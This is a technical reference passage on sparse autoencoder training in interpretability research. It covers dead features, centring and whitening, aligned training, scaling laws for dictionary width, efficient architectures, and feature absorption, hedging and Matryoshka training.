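TopK sets a higher bar. When the outlier ratio is large, the shifts differ so much between features that nearly the same $k$ features win on every token. To fire even once, a feature must reach the level that only $k$ of the $M$ shifts exceed. That level is $t_k$ standard deviations of the shifts, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/M)$. The feature can still get help from its largest signal, so it dies if its shift is below $t_k\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{n} - C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts again gives

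$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\text{outlier ratio}}\right)$$

For example, suppose the outlier ratio is 15, $k = 64$ and $M = 8{,}192$. Then $C$ divided by the outlier ratio is $4.26/15 = 0.284$, and $\Phi(-0.284)$ is about 0.39, so ReLU alone silences about 39% of features. With $t_k = 2.42$, the second formula gives $\Phi(2.42 - 0.284)$, or about 0.98, so about 98% of features would never enter the top 64, including those that ReLU silences. Only about 130 of the 8,192 features would ever fire.

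These predictions are close to the observed rates. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have an outlier ratio of about 15, and about 98% of features started out dead in both cases. As the ratio grows without limit, the first rate approaches 50%, because a random row is equally likely to point towards or away from the mean. The second rate approaches $1 - 64/8{,}192$, or 99.2%.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. Although the formulas have no fitted parameters, the outlier ratio correlated strongly with the initial death rate, with rank correlations of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

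Before calculating the ratio, the researchers normalise every token's activation to the same length. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was negative. The first formula also overestimates the share of dead features by 5 to 15 percentage points in some layers of the protein models. This happens because some tokens there produce signals of 8 standard deviations or more, which activate features that the formula counts as dead.

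### Why AuxK fails at high outlier ratios

Training can revive some of these dead features. On artificial data with an outlier ratio of 20, most of the features initially excluded from the top $k$ recovered within about 200,000 steps. The features initially in the top $k$ learned to reproduce the mean and then weakened, which let others in.

Features with permanently negative pre-activations took much longer to recover. They can recover only as the shared centre point $b_{dec}$ moves towards the mean and removes their shift. When $b_{dec}$ was frozen, these features never recovered.

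The centre point learns slowly because the features learn to reproduce a large mean first, leaving little error to move it. The features learn faster because the gradient of an encoder weight grows with the size of its input, while the gradient of the centre point does not. With the features frozen, the centre point covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had covered only 87% after a million. At outlier ratios of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

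AuxK doesn't speed this up, but it helps features with positive pre-activations stay above zero while the winning features weaken. Without it, many of them would become permanently negative. At ratios of 10 to 20, AuxK prevents a large share of the lasting deaths. At 30 and above, most of the permanently negative features were negative from the start, and AuxK gives them no gradient. On the real models with the highest death rates, AuxK could not bring the rate below 75%.

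The outlier ratio alone doesn't determine how fast features recover. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have similar ratios, but the mean activation vector is about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3, so the centre point has much further to move. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

### Centring and whitening

If the mean of the activations causes dead features, subtracting it should prevent them. This only requires setting $b_{dec}$ to the centre of the activations before training, and it adds no computation when the autoencoder runs. The table shows the percentage of features that are dead at the start of training, for the layer of each model where the most features remain dead after centring.

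| Model and layer | No centring | Centring | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaFold3 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 98.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Evo1 (genomic), layer 14 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

The benefit of centring lasts through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training without centring, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. The live features were also more useful with centring. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features had good detectors for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary four times as large had good detectors for 73.

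The choice of centre affects the number of initial deaths. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely long activations pull the ordinary average away from the typical token. Centring one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B on this average increased initial deaths from 58% to 92%. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Doing so eliminated initial deaths in that layer.

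The problem in Evo1 is different, because 99% of the variance in its activations lies in just four of their 4,096 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Features that line up with those four directions are selected over the others on every token, even after centring. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. But errors in directions that hardly varied before then count as much as errors in the main ones, so the autoencoder is trained on a different objective. The researchers recommend whitening only when the variance is concentrated in very few directions.

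Bricken and colleagues had already set the centre point to the mean activation in 2023, but later Anthropic recipes dropped this step. OpenAI's recipe includes centring, yet OpenAI found that 90% of features still died without other measures, which suggests that feature death has other causes too.

A heavy sparsity penalty may stop features from activating. When Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU autoencoder that began with no dead features, the heaviest L1 penalty they tried still left about 80% of them dead. The optimiser can also cause the problem, because it bases each step partly on past gradients. These are out of date for a feature that has long been inactive, so when the feature briefly activates, it may get a disproportionately large update that makes it inactive again. Centring removes the main cause of dead features in many protein and vision models. It may matter less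 for language models, where the team could already train autoencoders of 8,192 features with none dead.

### Aligned training

Centring changes where training starts, whereas *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) restricts the weights throughout training. In the trained autoencoders the paper examined, the inner product of a feature's encoder row and decoder direction, $w_i \cdot d_i$, was near 1 for many features but near 0 for a second group. Features with higher values were more likely to have a counterpart in another dictionary (correlation 0.65) and had somewhat higher autointerpretability scores (correlation 0.32).

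A single feature shows why 1 is a natural value. To reconstruct an activation $\alpha d$ exactly, the feature must take the value $\alpha$. Without biases, that means $w \cdot (\alpha d) = \alpha$, so $w \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training imposes this on every feature by calculating the encoder row from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}\, d_i$$

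For example, if $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $a_i$ is (1, 1), their inner product is 1.4. The formula subtracts 0.4 times $d_i$ from $a_i$ and gives (0.76, 0.68), whose inner product with $d_i$ is 1.

This constraint is weaker than using the same weights for the encoder and decoder, because encoder rows can still tilt away from similar features. The tilted rows in the toy example at the start of this reference satisfy it. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, both methods reduced dead features, but sharing the weights made reconstruction worse, while aligned training improved it.

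The experiments used ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. For ReLU autoencoders with the narrowest dictionary, standard training left about 20% of features dead, while aligned training left almost none. Aligned training also improved reconstruction at the same L0 for ReLU autoencoders of every width, but for TopK and BatchTopK it helped mainly at low L0. It also worked when combined with p-annealing, which alone left about 27% of features dead.

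Agreement between training runs also improved. The researchers trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts, matched each feature in one dictionary to its nearest counterpart in the other, and averaged the cosine similarities. Pairs of aligned dictionaries with 65,000 features were consistently more alike than pairs of standard ones.

The method adds no settings to tune, but the evidence comes from one layer each of two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Most runs used only 50 million tokens, although the gains in reconstruction and live features held in a test on Gemma with 500 million. When L0 was about 110 or lower, standard training did slightly better on Gemma in a test of removing an unwanted concept from a classifier.

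It is also unclear why the constraint prevents dead features. An inactive feature still gets no gradient under the constraint, so the method must work by keeping features from becoming inactive. But a feature with an inner product of 1 can still point away from the mean activation, and Brzozowski and Chung didn't test a model known for a high outlier ratio.

### Scoring by angle instead of size

Differences in length between tokens can also starve features. An ordinary pre-activation is proportional to the length of the centred activation, so long activations produce high readings for many features, even poorly matched ones. *Size Doesn't Matter* replaces it with

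$$e^{b}\,\lVert x - b_{dec} \rVert_2^{\,a}\,\cos(x - b_{dec},\, w_i) + b_{enc,i}$$

where training chooses $a$ and $b$. At $a = 1$ this is essentially the ordinary score, and at $a = 0$ only the angle counts. When all features shared one exponent, it settled at about 0.26. At that value, an activation ten times as long gives a reading only 1.8 times as high, before the bias.

Without an auxiliary loss, the new score kept more features alive. These are the results for autoencoders with 16,384 features on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, when each feature learned its own exponent:

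| Layer | Dead, ordinary score | Dead, cosine score | Gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 points |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 points |

The difference was even larger on Gemma 2 2B, where 54% to 69% of features were dead under the ordinary score and at most 0.1% were dead under the cosine score. A single shared exponent was less reliable, and at layer 18 of Qwen it left slightly more features dead than the ordinary score did.

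Both gains disappear when AuxK is on. At least 99% of features stay alive under either score, and reconstruction is practically the same. Most public recipes include AuxK or something similar, so cosine scoring has little practical value as a fix for dead features.

The cosine score still improves detection of known concepts, because even live features can waste space in the dictionary. In the main comparison, about 55,800 of the ordinary autoencoder's 65,536 features had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary. These features were alive, but 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. When the probes could use only features that both dictionaries shared, the cosine score's lead fell from 14.9 points to 2.0.

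The lead was also much smaller on Gemma, at 3.4 points, and disappeared in the deep layers of three older models that use a different form of normalisation.

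## How large should the dictionary be, and what does it cost to train?

A wider dictionary can represent more concepts, but it takes more computation and usually more text to train. Capturing rare concepts takes the most of both. Since 2024, researchers have measured how quickly the benefits of extra width diminish and tried several ways to train each feature with fewer resources.

### Why rare concepts need wide dictionaries

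*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, and a group of features about earthquakes appeared only in the two widest. Even in the widest, the team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Sonnet could list them all when asked.

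To find out which concepts get a feature, the team tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Sonnet a short prompt containing each name and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation picked out the named concept specifically. The team also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data.

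A concept's frequency largely predicted whether it had a feature. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The 34-million-feature dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature roughly coincided for all three dictionaries. By this rule, representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features.

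The training loss can favour splitting a common feature over learning a rare one. A feature reduces the average loss by the error it removes each time it fires, multiplied by how often it fires. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A feature for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens might remove an error of 1 each time, reducing the average loss by 0.0000001 per token. Splitting a common feature into two narrower ones might remove an error of only 0.01, but on one token in 1,000, which reduces the average loss by 0.00001 per token, or 100 times as much.

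The rule has some limits. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The test could also miss a feature that ranked sixth on the chosen prompt. And because the autoencoder's training text closely resembled Sonnet's, Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoder's text or in Sonnet's. If it matters in the autoencoder's, training on text rich in a rare concept might take less compute than widening the dictionary to get a feature for it.

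### Dividing a fixed budget

Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed compute budget, a wider dictionary must train on less text. In April 2024, Anthropic treated this trade-off as a scaling-law problem, as researchers do when choosing the size of a language model. It tried many combinations of width and training length for autoencoders trained on a four-layer model, and looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty.

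Templeton and colleagues did the same for Sonnet. With the best split between features and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. With 100 times the compute, the best split would therefore be somewhat more than 10 times as many features and fewer than 10 times as many steps, rather than the 10 times as many of each that equal growth would give.

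Researchers use these laws to minimise training loss, which is only a proxy for how useful the features are. Anthropic warned that this proxy is imperfect and might fail at a large enough scale. The 34-million-feature run gives some reason for concern, because most of its features were dead at the end even though the team chose the number of training steps to minimise loss for the available compute.

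### OpenAI's laws for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues found a similar power law between compute and reconstruction error on GPT-4, although their smallest autoencoders did not fit it. But they called choosing a width this way "arguably unprincipled". Minimising prediction loss makes sense for a language model because people use its predictions, but they train an autoencoder for its features and have little use for its reconstructions. Comparing errors across widths also favours the wider dictionary.

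Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders to convergence, the point at which further training barely reduces the error. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the dictionary's width to the power 0.65. A dictionary 128 times as wide would need about 23 times as many tokens, and each token would take 128 times the compute, so training would take about 3,000 times the compute in total. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if a feature has to appear a fixed number of times before training can learn it, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the width. The same dictionary would then need about 16,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues agree that the slower growth they measured can't continue forever, because the number of tokens from which each feature learns would approach zero.

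For autoencoders trained to convergence, they fitted one formula for the normalised error (the FVU) in terms of the width $M$ and the number of active features $k$:

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042 \ln k \ln M} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on the width, so it acts as a floor. At $k = 32$, the formula simplifies to about

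$$L(M, 32) = 1.49\, M^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

With 131,072 features, the first term is 0.22 and the total error is 0.42. With 16.8 million features, the first term is 0.10 and the total is 0.30. The formula gives lower errors at $k = 128$:

| Features | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The returns from width diminish quickly. At $k = 32$, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many features. Increasing the width from 16.8 million to about 1.2 billion features would achieve the next halving, but would reduce the total error only from 0.30 to 0.25. Width helps more when more features are active, because the product of the logarithms of width and $k$ has a negative coefficient.

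The figure of 0.30 is a prediction. OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on 40 billion tokens but didn't have enough compute to reach convergence. The formula also applies only when $k$ is small compared with the number of values in an activation, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

### What the floor may mean

Gao and colleagues included a floor because their power laws fitted much better with one. They hadn't expected it, since an arbitrarily wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, and they don't fully understand its cause. The floor is therefore a feature of the fitted curve over the widths they tested.

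Their main hypothesis is that activations contain a mixture of components, some with much less structure than others. They trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small, and found that the error fell in proportion to the dictionary's width raised to the power −0.04. For GPT-2's real activations, the exponent was about −0.26. At these rates, a dictionary 128 times as wide removes 72% of the reducible error on the real activations but only 18% of the error on noise. If part of each activation behaves like noise, the error on that part would fall so slowly that it would look irreducible.

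The missing part may still be useful to the language model but have a structure that a sparse sum of directions describes badly. For example, Templeton and colleagues think it plausible that some concepts occupy curved, higher-dimensional shapes. The floor also falls as $k$ rises, from about 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.18 at $k = 128$, so it depends partly on how many features the autoencoder may activate.

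The encoder may also contribute to GPT-4's error floor. OpenAI's law describes the lowest error that its training method can reach, and a better algorithm for choosing features can lower the error without changing the dictionary. Nobody has shown how much a stronger encoder would lower that floor.

### The cost for larger models and whole suites

Gao and colleagues found that, with $k$ fixed at 32, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the width increased. Larger models also usually have longer activation vectors, so each feature takes more memory and computation.

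When reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced GPT-4's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An explanation based only on these features would therefore leave out whatever makes GPT-4 better than that weaker model. Longer training might narrow the gap, since the autoencoder's training stopped before convergence. Good detectors for known concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens, so stopping early to save compute may miss useful features.

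Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet's middle layer. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself. This is a judgement, because they had no estimate of the total number of features.

Training also takes disk space, because many teams save activations and reuse them for several autoencoders. Eight billion activations with 3,600 values each, at two bytes per value, take up about 58 terabytes, and that covers only one site in one language model. Google DeepMind reports that producing Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total. The suite covers many layers of several Gemma 3 models, and the totals include transcoders and multi-layer models as well as ordinary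 autoencoders.

### Sparse kernels

An autoencoder with 16 million features and $k = 32$ uses only 32 decoder directions on each token. A standard implementation still multiplies by the whole decoder matrix, including the directions whose features are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote specialised GPU programs, called kernels, that skip the multiplications for zero features in the decoder and in the gradient calculations.

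The encoder still has to calculate every pre-activation to find the largest 32. This is the only remaining dense operation, and it limits the theoretical saving to a factor of six. In practice, it accounted for much of the remaining computation, and the pre-activations took up much of the memory. The kernels don't change the autoencoder's design, so they save compute without losing fidelity.

Without the kernels and OpenAI's other engineering work, such as splitting the largest autoencoder into 512 parts, training could be ten times slower at the largest scales.

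### Switch autoencoders

To reduce the encoder's compute, a method must avoid calculating every pre-activation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models, in which each input passes through only part of the network. Mudide and colleagues did this later in 2024 with Switch autoencoders, which divide the dictionary among many small autoencoders called experts. A trained router sends each activation to one expert. With 16.8 million features divided equally among 64 experts, the encoder calculates 262,144 pre-activations per token, plus 64 router scores.

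Switch autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at the same training compute and sparsity, but they did worse than TopK at the same width. A token can use features from only one expert, so a concept that occurs in many kinds of text may need a copy in several experts, leaving less room for other concepts. The design also doesn't save memory, because every expert's weights must still be stored.

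### Expander autoencoders

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) reduces the number of weights in the autoencoder. Each decoder direction can be nonzero at only a few positions, which are picked at random before training, and the encoder reuses the same weights. For Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 values, the most compressed version learns seven values for each of 16,384 directions, or 114,688 in total. A dense decoder would have 293 times as many.

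The positions of the nonzero values have to be well spread out. In a test on Pythia-70M with 200 nonzero values per direction, Mendoza-Smith confined each direction's nonzero values to one of a few separate blocks of positions. The share of dead features rose from 0.7% to 6.2%, and reconstruction got worse.

The paper's headline result is that the most compressed Qwen dictionary keeps 84% of the dense dictionary's loss recovered, which makes the loss in performance look smaller than it is. Loss recovered falls from 98.3% to 82.8%, so the remaining damage to the model's predictions rises from 1.7% to 17.2% of the damage done by zeroing the activation, about a tenfold increase.

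A dense dictionary with fewer features can also have the same number of decoder values. The table compares the two approaches at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active features per token.

| Dictionary | Decoder values | Loss recovered, Qwen | Loss recovered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16,384 features | 33.6 million | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Expander, 102 values per direction | 1.67 million | 91.9% | 75.8% |
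| Dense, 816 features | 1.67 million | 94.5% | 87.3% |
| Expander, 30 values per direction | 0.49 million | 89.4% | 70.7% |
| Dense, 240 features | 0.49 million | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| Expander, 7 values per direction | 0.11 million | 82.8% | 60.8% |

The smaller dense dictionaries do better on both models, although Expander autoencoders came out ahead in the same comparison on Pythia-70M. Mendoza-Smith attributes much of the difference on the larger models to the encoder. He replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks one feature at a time and, after each pick, recalculates the strengths of all the features chosen so far. When each dictionary had 0.49 million decoder values, the dense one's lead almost disappeared on Llama, and the Expander one moved slightly ahead on Qwen. When each had 1.67 million, the dense dictionary still led by about 8 percentage points on Llama.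 Matching pursuit processes about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder.

Loss recovered doesn't show which dictionary is more useful, since a dictionary with 240 features can't have a separate one for each of thousands of concepts. Heavy compression also seems to make features harder to understand. On Pythia-70M, two language models rated the coherence of 25 features from each design on a scale from 1 to 5. Expander features with 200 nonzero values averaged 3.72, about the same as the dense dictionary's 3.59, while those with seven averaged 2.83. The largest dictionary tested had 16,384 features, far fewer than the millions at which saving memory would matter most.

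## Why do features split and absorb one another, and does nested training help?

Widening a dictionary can also split a feature for a general concept into several specific features, or the general feature may remain but stop firing in some places where it should. In late 2024, two groups independently developed Matryoshka autoencoders, which train dictionaries of several widths inside one another to protect general features.

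### Splitting and composition

Feature splitting happens when several specific features in a wide dictionary replace one broader feature from a narrower dictionary. For example, features for algebra and geometry may replace a single feature for mathematics. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask et al., 2024) found that a wide dictionary contains both new features and versions of those in a narrower one. The new features are easy to identify because their decoder directions have low cosine similarity with all those in the narrower dictionary. In later work, Leask and others found that when they doubled a dictionary's width, only about a third of the features in the wider one represented new concepts.

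Splitting is often harmless. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", and together they still detect the letter. But the general concept no longer has its own feature, even though the language model may use it as a single concept.

In a related fault, called feature composition, the autoencoder merges independent concepts that occur together. Suppose a dataset contains shapes in ten colours and ten forms. A dictionary with a separate feature for each colour and each shape needs 20 features, two of which are active at a time. A dictionary with 100 features can instead give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but it leaves no feature for red alone.

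### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature seems to track a concept but fails to fire on certain examples, because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the fault and explained it with an example about spelling. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is then (1, 0), leaving aside the word's own meaning, and the activation for "short" is (1, 1), because "short" also starts with S. Two different autoencoders reconstruct both words perfectly:

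| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General feature, encoder row | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| General feature, decoder direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Specific feature, encoder row | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Specific feature, decoder direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on "sun" | General | General |
| Active on "short" | Both | Specific only |

With absorption, the "short" feature supplies both directions, and the −1 in the general feature's encoder row switches the general feature off. Suppose the general concept occurs on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%. Separate features then average $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ active features per token. With absorption, the general feature fires on only 20% of tokens, so the average falls to $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$ with the same reconstruction.

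Under an L1 penalty, even partial absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove this with an encoder row of $(1, -\delta)$ for the general feature and a decoder direction of $(\delta, 1)$ for the specific one. On "short", the general feature has strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific one has strength 1, so the total falls steadily from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof lets the specific feature's direction grow longer, which exaggerates the reduction, but the total still falls from 2 to about 1.41 if every direction has length one. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but they still benefit from absorption because it frees a place among the $k$ active features for another feature.

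Autoencoders trained on artificial data with these frequencies behaved as predicted. They learned all the concepts correctly when the concepts were independent, but absorption appeared when the specific concept occurred only with the general one. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. In data where 5% of the specific concept's occurrences were without the general one, the general feature fired at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

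### The first-letter test

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption because the right answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. They then looked for matching features in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. No autoencoder's features detected first letters as well as the probes did.

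One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S. Switching it off had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from it, so that direction was the part that mattered for spelling.

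To measure how common absorption is, the team first finds the feature that best detects a letter, then adds further features only if each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The size of this set is the number of features the letter has split into. Next, the team collects tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires, and estimates how much each active feature contributes to the correct answer. A token counts as absorption if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by a clear margin and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

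The team found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including TopK and L1 ones trained on Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, as expected if the pressure for sparsity causes it. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it misses cases where two features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

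Absorption is a serious problem when a feature is used as a detector, because examples of where the feature fires don't show where it should have fired but didn't. If a feature for deceptive text had such gaps, a person monitoring it would have no warning.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. If a concept has no feature of its own, the autoencoder mixes part of it into the features of correlated concepts. Similar mixing occurs when L0 is too low, but the cause there is too few active features rather than too few features in the dictionary.

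Take the same two concepts, but suppose that the dictionary has room for only one feature. The general concept occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with the specific one on 5%. A feature that points along (1, 0) misses the specific concept on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. If the feature points along (0.97, 0.23) instead, the error is 0.053 when the general concept is alone and 0.553 when both are present, and the average is

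$$0.20 \times 0.053 + 0.05 \times 0.553 \approx 0.038$$

so the mixed feature wins. An autoencoder trained on data with these frequencies did learn such a mixture, with about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one. A heavier L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed feature fires on exactly the same tokens as the pure one.

When the concepts were only loosely correlated, a heavy enough penalty prevented hedging, because a mixed feature would also fire on tokens that contain only the second concept. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the feature acquired a negative component, and the penalty made no difference. When the concepts were independent, the feature did not mix them, because the decoder bias made up for the missing one.

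| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Concepts with their own features | Both | Only one |
| Necessary relation | One concept (nearly) implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general feature | Its encoder row gains a negative component of the specific concept | Its encoder row and decoder direction both gain a positive component |
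| Gets worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should move along the new feature's direction. They compared this movement with movement along random directions, and trained a copy without the extra features to control for the effect of further training.

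On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Part of this trend may come from the measure, which averages over all the old features after new ones are added. Adding 64 features to a dictionary of 128 is a large change, but adding 64 to a dictionary of 65,536 leaves most of the old features with no related new one.

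In one example, the researchers added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to fire on CSS files (which control a web page's appearance) linked in HTML code. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responds to "rel", the HTML attribute that commonly introduces such links.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, make absorption costly by requiring the general features to work without the specific ones. The dictionary has a fixed order, and training scores several reconstructions, each using only the features up to a certain point, called a prefix:

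$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths (including the full width), and the last term is the AuxK loss. The first features contribute to every reconstruction, so the loss is lower when they represent concepts that are useful on many tokens. The last features contribute only to the full reconstruction, so they can specialise.

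In the spelling example, the general feature comes first and the specific one second, and the two prefixes contain one and two features. With separate features, the first prefix returns (1, 0) on "short", which gives an error of 1, and the second prefix has an error of 0. With absorption, the general feature is off, so the first prefix returns (0, 0) and has an error of 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active feature, but it now increases the reconstruction loss.

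Noa Nabeshima, in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), drew prefix lengths at random for each training batch. She scored ten prefixes per batch, and the features looked similar when she tried 100. In the other version, a group led by Bart Bussmann fixed five prefix lengths before training and used BatchTopK. Nabeshima tested her method on artificial data and a small model trained on children's stories, while Bussmann's group used Gemma 2 2B. Nabeshima and Bussmann's group then combined their work in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which found fixed prefixes slightly better on Gemma. Google DeepMind later adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2.

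On the children's stories, for example, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the female-words feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-words feature that still fired on "Lily".

### Effects on Gemma 2 2B

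For the main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 features and a first prefix of 2,048. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nested training greatly reduces absorption and only slightly worsens reconstruction. Some loss is inevitable, since absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct more with the same number of active features. At higher L0, the reconstructions had higher squared error than those of other designs but did about as well when substituted into the language model.

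Matryoshka autoencoders also did best in two tests of concept erasure. The first starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman. Removing the gender features should force the classifier to rely on profession, so its accuracy afterward measures how cleanly the gender information was removed. The second test removes the features for one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others don't. Matryoshka decoder directions were also less similar to one another than those in the other designs, which suggests less composition.

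The results on other measures are weaker. In sparse probing with a single feature, Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at every L0 but was the best design over only part of the range. Its autointerpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's. Earlier experiments with the fixed-prefix version, in December 2024, had mixed results on probing. The later features in the dictionary also scored slightly lower on interpretability than those of comparable BatchTopK autoencoders, but all the scores were between 0.84 and 0.88, so this difference may be noise.

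The benefit of nested training grows with width. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka autoencoders improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. Training with five prefixes takes about 50% longer. The absorption figures come only from first letters, a hierarchy that researchers chose because it is easy to check, so we can only infer whether general features for subjects such as medicine or law are equally intact.

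### Do the inner dictionaries hedge?

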